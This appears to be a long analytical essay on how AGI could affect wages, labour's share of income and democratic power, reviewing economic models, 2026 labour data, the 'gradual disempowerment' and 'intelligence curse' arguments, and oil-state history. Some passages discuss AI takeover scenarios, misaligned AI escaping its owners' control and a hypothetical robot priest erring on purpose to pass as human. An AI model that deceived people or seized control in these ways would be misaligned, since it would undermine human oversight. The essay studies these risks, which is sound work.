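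These results are more compatible with Restrepo's than the word "collapse" suggests. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation returns the wage to its level in an economy with no automation, but not below it. Workers lose what they had gained while machines could do only part of the work.

A government could try to keep automation at the pace that is best for wages. Korinek and Suh find that, in the twenty-year scenario, the government would begin slowing automation in about year 14, and wages would then keep growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually forgo almost all of what it could have produced.

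### Comparative advantage and new jobs

Economists commonly argue that people would still have some work even if machines were better than them at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. In the same way, using AI systems for more valuable tasks would leave some work to people.

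This is right, and it is why wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model. The haulers stay in haulage, where they save the most compute. But comparative advantage only determines who should do which work. It doesn't guarantee anyone a large share of the proceeds. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much bigger than the other, the big one may produce some of everything, and its costs then set the prices. The secretary's job is safe while the only alternative is the lawyer's own time, but it pays very little once the lawyer can get the typing done for the price of running a laptop.

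A more hopeful reply is that new technology has historically created new kinds of work. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, report that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also show that automation can help workers whose tasks it takes over. Over roughly forty years of computerisation, software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks and left the expert ones, so their wages rose by 39 per cent although their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks to software. More people could then do the job, so wages fell by 13 per cent and the number of clerks rose by 175 per cent.

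All of this happened while machines could do only some tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine basic abilities people already had. Their example is prompt engineering, writing good instructions for AI systems, which consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. A machine that could do each of these things could do the job as soon as it appeared. New work could still help people for decades if AGI is slow to arrive, but it is hard to see how it would keep human labor scarce afterwards.

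### Land and energy

If the ten workers who walked out of the AGI economy have to rent land and buy electricity, they must bid against companies that want both for data centres, and their old way of life may cost more than it yields. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee about wages fails once something other than compute and labour is scarce. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

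Korinek and Suh's results are bleaker. They add a fixed resource, such as minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of income, and rerun the slow scenario in which wages had risen indefinitely. Wages now peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though machines still can't do some tasks. The fixed resource causes returns to fall as capital accumulates, so capital stops growing fast enough to keep labour scarce.

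Wages could then fall below subsistence, because nothing in these models ties a wage to the price of food. An employer won't pay more for a worker than for a machine that can do the same job. If the machine needs less land and energy than it takes to feed and house a person, the wage won't cover food and housing. Korinek and Stiglitz warned about this kind of competition between people and machines for land and energy.

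Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a rise in humanity's total income would not help a tenant who owns no land and whose wage has fallen below her rent.

### Physical work

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that skills people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, take far more computing than skills they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara applies this to Restrepo's model and concludes that labour could permanently keep a substantial share of income. If no one could ever automate haulage in the two-job economy, haulers would receive half of all income regardless of the amount of compute. With 39,600 units of compute, they would earn 995 out of a total of 1,990, compared with 100 out of 10,000 under full automation.

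Moravec's paradox alone doesn't show that human work would keep a large share of income. Restrepo's model already allows some jobs to need much more compute than others, which only delays their automation. As Bara acknowledges, labour's share stays positive in the long run only if some essential physical task is impossible to automate with any amount of compute, or if compute stops growing. The first seems unlikely, because human bodies do all of these tasks on roughly the power of an old light bulb. The second is more plausible, because land and energy are limited. Even then, people would keep a large share only if compute levelled off early enough.

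In Bara's numerical example, computers take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. These dates are unreliable because he cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can do about 10^22 operations per second, but uses 10^22 as the figure for a whole year. If only that error were corrected, computers would take over the physical task after about six years. His example also assumes only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would make that date later.

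### Services that people want from people

Some customers want a human to do the work, not just the result. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still prefer to watch humans play. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, and he asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. They probably wouldn't, but a couple who want their friend to conduct their wedding want that particular person, and no amount of compute would make a machine their friend.

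How much this matters depends on how people spend money as they get richer. If the owners of compute always spent 5 per cent of their income on services that only people could provide, labour's share could never fall below 5 per cent. The price of those services would rise with the economy, which would make them a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition. If the owners instead bought a fixed number of live concerts and put the rest of their income into more data centres, labour's share would still go to zero. The models rest on an assumption about this spending, which will depend on the tastes of people who don't exist yet.

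Societies could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. They doubt that all these jobs would last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer and more consistent, defendants might object to being tried by a person. It may also become hard to tell who is human, since a robot priest could make small mistakes on purpose to avoid suspicion.

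### Checking the machines

If AI does the work, people may still have to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this checking will be the main limit on growth. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Income should therefore shift towards people who can check what AI systems produce and accept liability when it goes wrong.

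Catalini and colleagues don't expect this role to be secure. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a law firm that automates its juniors' tasks will have fewer experienced lawyers in fifteen years. When the remaining experts write down what they know, the records become training data that helps AI replace them. Companies may be tempted to use AI to check AI, but the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. They can also skip verification, keep the profits and leave the risk to everyone else.

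That last possibility weakens the argument as a defence of human wages. Even if only people can verify something properly, they may go unpaid if nobody insists on it. Safety inspectors have jobs largely because the law requires inspections. If AI systems became reliable checkers, verification would be one more task with a finite α. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of people and computers were briefly better at chess than computers alone. People might still want a human to have the final say, but then they would be paying for control, whether or not the human improved the result.

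### AI and employment in late 2026

AI systems can now do a good deal of paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

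The effect on employment is much harder to find. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, HRD America reported, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Total hours worked didn't change, so businesses produced more with the same amount of labour. Indeed Hiring Lab had described a similar pattern earlier in the year, with employers getting more out of their existing staff and hiring few new people.

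The gap between what AI can do and whom it replaces has ordinary causes. The index covers only projects that freelancers can do remotely, which leaves out nurses, electricians and anyone whose job involves dealing with the same colleagues every day. A success rate of 41 per cent is also less useful than it sounds, because clients don't know in advance which projects will turn out well. Someone competent has to check all of them and redo more than half. If the rate reached 95 per cent, many clients might stop checking, and the effect on jobs could be much larger than the earlier improvement would suggest.

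Labour's share of income has changed more than employment has. According to the Bureau, workers received 52.7 per cent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. Both figures are well below the roughly 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues gave for the past century.

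Most of the fall in US workers' share of national income came before chatbots existed, so AI cannot explain most of it. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Economists disagree about how much of the decline reflects weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that even the recent productivity gains predate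 AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*.

Low unemployment isn't strong evidence against Restrepo's prediction, because people in his model keep their jobs while their share of income disappears. A falling labour share would be better evidence for it, but only if the fall sped up as AI took over more work and economists could rule out causes that predate AI. The data so far don't establish either.

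Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. They think political trouble could come before human work became worthless. If labour's share of income fell steeply over the next decade or two, they consider it plausible that democracies would fail while people still had jobs.

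## The argument that people lose power when institutions stop needing them

A falling labour share would endanger democracy only if democracy depends on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it does, and that markets and cultures depend on people in much the same way. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, which it might do for two reasons. A government that builds schools because voters demand them is explicitly aligned, since people are steering it on purpose. If it builds them because employers and tax offices need people who can read, it is implicitly aligned, and it might build them even if nobody asked.

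### Six steps from dependence to disempowerment

In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well.
2. They do so because people steer them deliberately, and because they depend on people's work, thinking and cooperation.
3. AI will end that dependence by doing what people do better or more cheaply.
4. Once institutions no longer depend on people, votes, purchases and other deliberate controls will weaken too.
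5. When one institution stops serving people, it will make the others serve them less well.
6. People will therefore lose influence over all of them, and they won't be able to win it back.

Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that harm people, and that AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, gave an example in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Many video makers know that clickbait wastes their viewers' time, but they lose their audience if they make anything better. Giving each of them a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't change what the market rewards.

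The argument depends mostly on the claim that deliberate controls would weaken. If AI ended institutions' dependence on people but elections worked as before, people could vote to restore whatever protection they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence accounts for most of the alignment between governments and the governed, and for much of the vote's power. They admit that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has been able to test the claim directly.

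### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Most governments rely heavily on taxing their own people. This gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay, since collecting taxes would be much harder if everybody had to be forced. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, a government that neglected its schools would lose little money. States that depend on oil revenue already show some of this indifference.

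Governments also depend on people to use force. They can't antagonise their soldiers or their soldiers' families too much, because the army could overthrow them or stand aside while somebody else did. Duvenaud points out that human soldiers also make it hard to bluff about having taken power. If a man announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can ring soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access might take over without persuading anybody. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

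Officials also restrain governments, though less visibly. Laws leave gaps, and officials fill them with judgement, as when a housing officer gives a family another week to find a missing document. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI administration could be more efficient and less corrupt. But a government that had automated its offices could change the outcome of every case overnight, with no staff to object. Ministers might also rely on AI systems to advise them, draft their bills and interpret existing law.

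Of these, the use of force is the best reason to think that votes depend on people being needed. An election matters because the losers leave office. If they refuse, removing them today depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks no longer obeying them. The vote would lose this backing if machines did all three jobs and obeyed whoever was in office. The machines could instead follow the constitution, so much would depend on who wrote their instructions.

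### Wages, strikes and spending

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how an economy can serve people without anybody planning it. A person in a rich city can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and can usually afford it because he or she does something useful too. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, so companies mostly make what people want.

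Here being needed gives people control directly, because each purchase influences what gets produced in proportion to the money spent. In the two-job economy described earlier, workers' pay doubled but ended up as 1 per cent of all income. They could buy more than before, but they would have almost no effect on what the economy as a whole produced.

Strikes would lose their force because employers could replace strikers with AI. People would also lose the influence they have by declining to work for a company. A company with a bad reputation now has to pay more to attract good staff or else change its conduct, but it could buy competent AI workers at the same price as any other company.

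Companies need somebody to buy their products, but no single company gains much by keeping people solvent if they will spend the money elsewhere. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine add that companies and governments could trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves. The owners would also have their own projects to pay for, such as settling Mars or making their position secure. Much of the economy could then run without ordinary consumers.

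### Ideas that needed living hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas, customs and works of art that spread from person to person. Harmful customs can survive, but one that destroys too many of its followers disappears with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to sex and violence. A sect like that has few children and can't defend itself, and a crusade crushed the Cathars in the thirteenth century.

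AI systems can now write songs, hold conversations and pass ideas to later AI systems through training text. An idea might therefore spread even if it harmed people or made no sense to them. It might also spread too fast for people to learn to resist it, the way they slowly learned to distrust spam.

Sydney, a moody and defensive character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early example of a cultural pattern persisting in AI models. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because Sydney amused or alarmed them, so the case does not show that culture no longer needs people.

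Duvenaud's own example has the same weakness. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, users who had formed close relationships with it protested so strongly that the company couldn't ignore them. Nobody had planned for people to campaign for a chatbot, but Duvenaud concedes that these users wanted more GPT-4o and got it.

People with money can keep paying for films and books they like, so the loss of culture may largely follow from the loss of income. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, made this point, Duvenaud agreed that human tastes would keep a niche while people had resources. He fears that the niche would be tiny beside a culture of machines talking to machines. Living next to that culture might be strange, but it would threaten people only if it affected what happened to them.

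### Competition and the decision not to train people

This can happen even if nobody wants people out of the way. Duvenaud imagines machines becoming much safer surgeons than people, so that a hospital that insisted on a human surgeon would seem to be risking its patients' lives. A company that had people check every decision would fall behind its competitors, and a country with human generals might fear losing a war. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and following safety rules, while AI systems bring few such costs.

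Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that people would, in principle, remain employable at some wage, but he doubts that employers would bother to hire them. Even if it were legal, few companies would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, because supervising them would cost more than they produced. This is a fair challenge to Restrepo's model, which assumes that an extra worker always adds something to output and never slows the machines down.

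People could start to lose their skills before AI can replace them. A student deciding whether to train for ten years as a radiologist has to guess whether the job will still exist. Her hospital makes a similar guess when it chooses between funding training posts and buying software. If many students and hospitals decide against training, the country will have too few radiologists and will need the software, even if they overestimated what it could do. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. People could lose some of their leverage this way years before AGI arrives, or even if it never does.

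It is uncertain how strong the pressure from competition would be. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to take away people's rights. Rich countries today spend most of their income on things other than winning wars, which suggests that they have some slack. Duvenaud replied that governments could save themselves by coordinating, but would have to do it early.

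### How one failure leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions correct each other, such as governments regulating companies and newspapers exposing governments, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislators and public opinion. AI companies could likewise use their wealth to win looser rules and friendlier coverage, then use the looser rules to become wealthier. Every institution would also have its own reasons to replace people, so there might be none left that could correct the others.

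The tobacco example also supports a more hopeful reading. Medical research, lawsuits and taxes eventually worked against the industry, and smoking in the United States has fallen by more than two thirds since the 1960s. If influence can travel in either direction, the connections between institutions are not enough reason to expect the worst. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on AI pushing every institution the same way at about the same time. It also matters that the doctors, jurors and legislators who acted against the tobacco industry were people whose own health smoking could harm.

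Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be permanent. They point out that even brutal regimes of the past needed people, which left their subjects some influence, and that regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. An automated state might not collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* places the point of no return at 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 with them, but these figures come from a simulation and are weak evidence about real governments. The claim that the loss would be permanent is most plausible if the state has automated its police and army. Otherwise, people who had lost their jobs and their influence could still bring down a government.

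### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a related argument that is clearer about who benefits. They assume that AGI will take immense capital to build and run, so a few companies and states will control it, along with the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. They expect progress to be gradual enough for several of these powers to compete, and they think people will control the AI systems for at least a while. Under these conditions, they argue, powerful actors that get their income from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, which they call the intelligence curse.

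Drago and Laine argue that companies and governments invest in people now because they benefit from what people produce. Silicon Valley companies have given engineers stock options, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service doesn't raise revenue much, but losing an engineer to a competitor is expensive. Governments similarly build schools, roads and fair courts because educated and secure people produce more that they can tax. If AGI replaced human labor, they argue, the state would lose this reason to pay for schools, even if most parents still wanted human teachers.

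Drago and Laine suggest that the curse would be taking hold if AI companies came to supply as much of a government's revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue. This measure is useful because anyone can check it, though Norway shows that a government can reach the threshold and still treat people very well.

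The two arguments differ mainly in who loses power. In the intelligence curse, it passes from most people to an elite. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the elite would lose it too, as AI systems made decisions too fast and too complex for even their owners to follow. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that their paper gives little argument for this unless the AI systems are misaligned. He asks why the few dozen people who might run the leading companies and countries would compete so hard that they all lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were heading for catastrophe.

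In the interview, Duvenaud answers by pointing to the founders of the AI companies. Several became convinced that AI might destroy humanity, and each concluded that he had to build it himself to have any say. Duvenaud says that these are the people we would be relying on to cooperate, and that they have already failed to do so.

This is good evidence that people who see a danger may still race towards it, but weaker evidence that they would lose control of their own companies, since they still give the orders and collect the profits. Without misaligned AI, then, the case that most people would lose power is stronger than the case that everyone would, though the difference might not matter much to a family with no job and no political influence.

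### How well institutions served people before AI

Some critics reject the argument's starting point because they think institutions were already failing people and the public was already losing the ability to notice and correct the failures. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups wanted, and concluded that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other political scientists dispute how much this matters, partly because rich and middle-class Americans agree on most questions.

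If the critics are right, disempowerment could begin sooner and go faster than Kulveit and colleagues expect. That would not refute them, because they claim only that institutions now serve people to some degree and that AI threatens this. Duvenaud goes further than the critics in thinking that people's control over their governments is already very weak. He thinks this has been tolerable only because governments need people, and told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

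But Gilens and Page's findings also count against this defence. Employers and the treasury needed American workers throughout those two decades, yet according to these findings, being needed gave workers little influence over policy. At most, it gave the government a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. On this reading, people who stopped being useful would mainly lose a guarantee of decent treatment, since they never had much control over policy.

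### Dependence or decency

A regime can badly mistreat people it needs. Duvenaud says that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people, because they needed the rest, and he mentions Cambodia as perhaps the most extreme case. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodians in under four years, while depending on the population to grow rice.

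His evidence from Canada is milder. He thinks the government shortened its Covid lockdowns because the economy needed people to go out and work. During a later wildfire season, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods but let industrial activity continue. The wildfire case fits his view well, since officials accepted a risk from industry that they wouldn't accept from people walking for pleasure. The lockdowns are harder to interpret, because voters were also tired of them.

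People who aren't needed are often treated decently too, but goodwill may not be the reason, as with spending on the very old. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to separate leverage from goodwill. The model describes bargaining between people and AI systems, but if AI remains a tool, the other side is whoever controls it.

Suppose the two sides divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the stronger side could produce without people. If it cares nothing for them, it can keep everything and produce θ, or give them x and produce 1 − x with their help. It gains from sharing only if

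x < 1 − θ

AI also makes resources go further. If it makes them ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. If the stronger side can produce half as much without people as with them, it still gains from giving them anything up to half of the resources. But if it can produce 95 per cent as much without them, it will give them less than 5 per cent, which is below the tenth they need.

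People can also get a share by threatening damage. If they could destroy a fraction γ of the stronger side's full output, the limit would rise to 1 − θ + γ. Once nobody needed them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of that output. A blockade of a given size destroys a smaller fraction of output as the economy grows.

After that, people depend on how much the stronger side cares about them. In the model, the stronger side gives their welfare a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives its own goal the remaining weight. If it no longer needs people and can choose the division itself, then in the same example it leaves them enough only if α is at least 0.73 when all the resources would yield 10 units of its goal, and at least 0.996 when they would yield 1,000. These numbers depend on how one measures each side's payoff. Mohseni's general result is that the required α approaches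 1 as the stronger side becomes more capable.

The result assumes the stronger side always has a use for more resources. A ruler who only wanted comfort and safety could have both and leave plenty for everybody else, so a little goodwill would be enough to provide for them. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition has "any intrinsic stopping point". This seems truer of countries in an arms race than of most rich individuals. Duvenaud concedes it could be very cheap to keep people alive, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" in which they end up without even a small income.

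Courts can protect people whom nobody needs or likes, but only if someone enforces the law against those who would gain by breaking it. Mohseni shows that if AI systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, considerate ones last only while someone reliably penalises the others. Regulators could impose that penalty, or customers could by leaving.

Norms and laws could still hold for a long time. Wiblin doubted that Britain would cancel its elections as soon as machines took over the work, and Duvenaud agreed. Duvenaud expects support for democracy to fade gradually, along with people's ability to object, and a gradual decline leaves time to act. His claim is weaker but more believable than the claim that governments treat people well because they need them.

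### What people would do about it

Several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* have asked for one complete story in which every step is plausible. Suppose AI systems are mostly honest, people own the companies, and there is no world war. If people then went hungry while data centres multiplied, it is hard to see what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to reverse this. Defenders of the paper answer that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and that a chief executive who sees the harm may be unable to stop it without losing to competitors. Critics can reply that shareholders don't need to understand a company to receive its profits, and that a law binding every competitor would solve the chief executive's problem.

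Jedlička thinks the argument is missing conflict. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes the run that ruins it. Similarly, the expectation of AGI could set off strikes, bans or political upheaval well before AGI exists. He calls such a rupture a social singularity. It could end the slide towards disempowerment or cause a different disaster, but it wouldn't be gradual. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, mostly to explain why an automated state could defeat it.

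Duvenaud's version involves more conflict. He expects that many people living on a state income would become full-time activists, because pressing the government for a bigger payment would be their only way to get richer. Governments can tolerate disruptive protests today because most people have jobs to go back to. He thinks governments would take away the freedom to protest this way if a third of the population could block roads all day. He cites the Canadian truckers who parked in the capital and honked for weeks in 2022 as an example of leverage that people would lose, since he says nobody will have a truck in future. The truckers are a doubtful example, though, because the government used emergency powers to clear them out.

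Wiblin saw a tension here, because people would have more time and better AI help to make trouble just as they were losing power. Duvenaud answered that this trouble would be the reason for the crackdown. But he assumes that the government would win, which depends on what it automates first. If most jobs disappear while soldiers and police officers are still human, people will have a strong motive to resist and a fair chance of success. If the government automates the army and police first, people may lose that chance before most of them see a need to resist.

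Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose their connection to the state until a person or an AI system takes over quickly. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. The estimate rests on his belief that competition will eventually win out over cooperation, though he says his intuitions on that question are "very weak".

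## What history shows about usefulness and political power

No known society has run without people's work, but some governments have needed their people much less than others. If being needed gives people power, governments funded by oil should be less democratic, and people should have won rights when rulers wanted them as soldiers or taxpayers. Both predictions are partly true. But some people have had no power even though the economy depended on them, and retired people now have a great deal of influence though they do very little work.

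### Oil and democracy

Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea of the rentier state to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He noticed that a government that didn't need its citizens' taxes could also afford to bribe or coerce its opponents. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. In Beblawi's definition, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent". Luciani contrasted production states, which must tax what their people produce, with allocation states, which mainly distribute money. Scholars used the phrase "no representation without taxation" to sum up the idea that people who fund a government can demand a say in return, while people who only receive its money are less likely to.

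These writers mostly studied the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian with or without oil. To get a proper comparison, Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether oil exports predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. He estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a state as dependent on it as Angola or Kuwait. By his estimate, new oil lowered the score most in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a field producing $10 billion a year would lower it by 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

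Ross also found that mineral exports did about as much harm as oil exports, while exports of food and other crops did none. This fits the idea that work gives people power, because farming employs many people and mining employs few. But crops also bring in little money that a government can easily seize, so the comparison can't separate the effect of people's work from that of the government's income.

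The main weakness is that Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Almost nothing else was significant either, apart from income and the country's earlier score.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to test whether resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They followed 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals and found only eight where democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 countries the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

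Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil began to hinder democratisation around 1980. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. One estimate puts governments' share of the profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they had no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states changed much more.

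The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends on when the curse is assumed to have begun. If it began in 1980, a large rise in oil income (one standard deviation, or about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the score drops by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause.

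The effect of AI income on political power may depend on who collects it. Before the 1970s, when private companies kept the profits from oil, it did little to protect autocrats. Governments that only taxed AI companies might be in a similar position, though the companies themselves could then become very powerful.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil harms democracy by more than a trivial amount. The most consistent finding is that oil helps autocracies survive, while studies of its effect on democracies disagree. Investors tend to avoid badly governed countries, so comparing countries by how much oil they produce probably understates the harm. Critics had suggested the opposite bias, that autocrats might pump more oil, which would make oil look harmful when it wasn't. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth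 on Development* uses petroleum geology to avoid the bias that arises when governance affects oil production, and finds that ignoring this bias often makes oil look less harmful than it is.

Smith and Waldner still think that any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Ross's own 2001 results give this view some support, since treating the peninsula as a special case cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60 per cent. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say scholars still disagree about whether a general curse exists, but there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

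### Norway

Norway had had parliamentary government since 1884 and universal suffrage since 1913 when companies found its first big oil field in 1969. The oil money went to a government that voters could already dismiss, and Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

There are other exceptions. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries with a weighted blend of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most of the 12, oil reduced democracy in the long run, but it did no harm where democracy was already strong. Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, though the result agrees with Ross's finding that oil does less damage in rich countries, which are mostly democratic.

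Oil therefore seems to help rulers refuse to share power more than it helps them take power back. That is encouraging for people who can already vote. But the Norwegian state has always relied on its people. Most adults there have jobs and pay tax on their wages, and the state couldn't run its hospitals or its army without them. Oil only somewhat reduced the state's need for its people, so Norway's democracy faced a much easier test than democracies would face after AGI.

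### Whether taxpayers demand more

Experiments have tested one step in the theory of the rentier state, the claim that people demand more from a government that taxes them. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a large Congolese city where the government sent property tax collectors to a random subset of 356 neighbourhoods. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax before. In the taxed neighbourhoods, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent in the others. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 per cent. Ross describes a similar experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a tax led people to monitor officials more closely and a windfall did not.

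Both experiments measured what citizens did, and neither shows that officials gave citizens more power. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that taxation would lead officials to do so, because heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to democracy. Still, the Congolese result suggests another way people could lose influence after AGI. If a government stopped taxing them, they might follow its actions less closely, even if it was still willing to listen.

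### Why elites extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poor people the vote in the nineteenth century to avoid revolution. In their view, paying the poor not to revolt wouldn't have worked, because nobody would have believed that the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

Suppose a revolution would make the poor better off by 5 a year, and the elite can pay them at most 10 in any year. If the poor could threaten revolt every year, the elite could buy them off. But if the chance came only once in ten years, perhaps during a slump, the elite would pay only in those years, and the poor could expect an average of 1 a year. They would do better to revolt while they could, unless the elite offered something lasting, such as the vote, which would let the poor set taxes even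 in years when they couldn't revolt.

Some of the best evidence comes from England, where farm labourers rioted across the countryside in 1830 and 1831 and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that those with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act passed the following year and enlarged the electorate from under half a million to about 800,000.

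These labourers had influence while machines were making them less useful, because they could still frighten voters. But they gained little from it themselves, and most farm labourers couldn't vote until 1884.

In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found a similar pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. But a revolution next door spreads hopes and ideas as well as fear, so the pattern may not be due to fear alone. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue instead that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to spend money on things like clean water rather than on favours for a few. And few of the governments that gave women the vote did so because they feared an armed uprising by women.

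If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people won the vote because they could revolt, whether or not anybody needed their work. AGI would then threaten the power to revolt mainly through automated armies and police. People who already had the vote would be safer than people who didn't, but only while elections remained hard to cancel.

### Mass armies

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argues that rulers who wanted to fight wars had to bargain for men and money with the people who could supply them. He traces parliaments, courts and eventually pensions partly to these bargains. His evidence spans a thousand years of European history, which gives him many cases, but the argument is hard to test because war, trade and religion were all changing at the same time.

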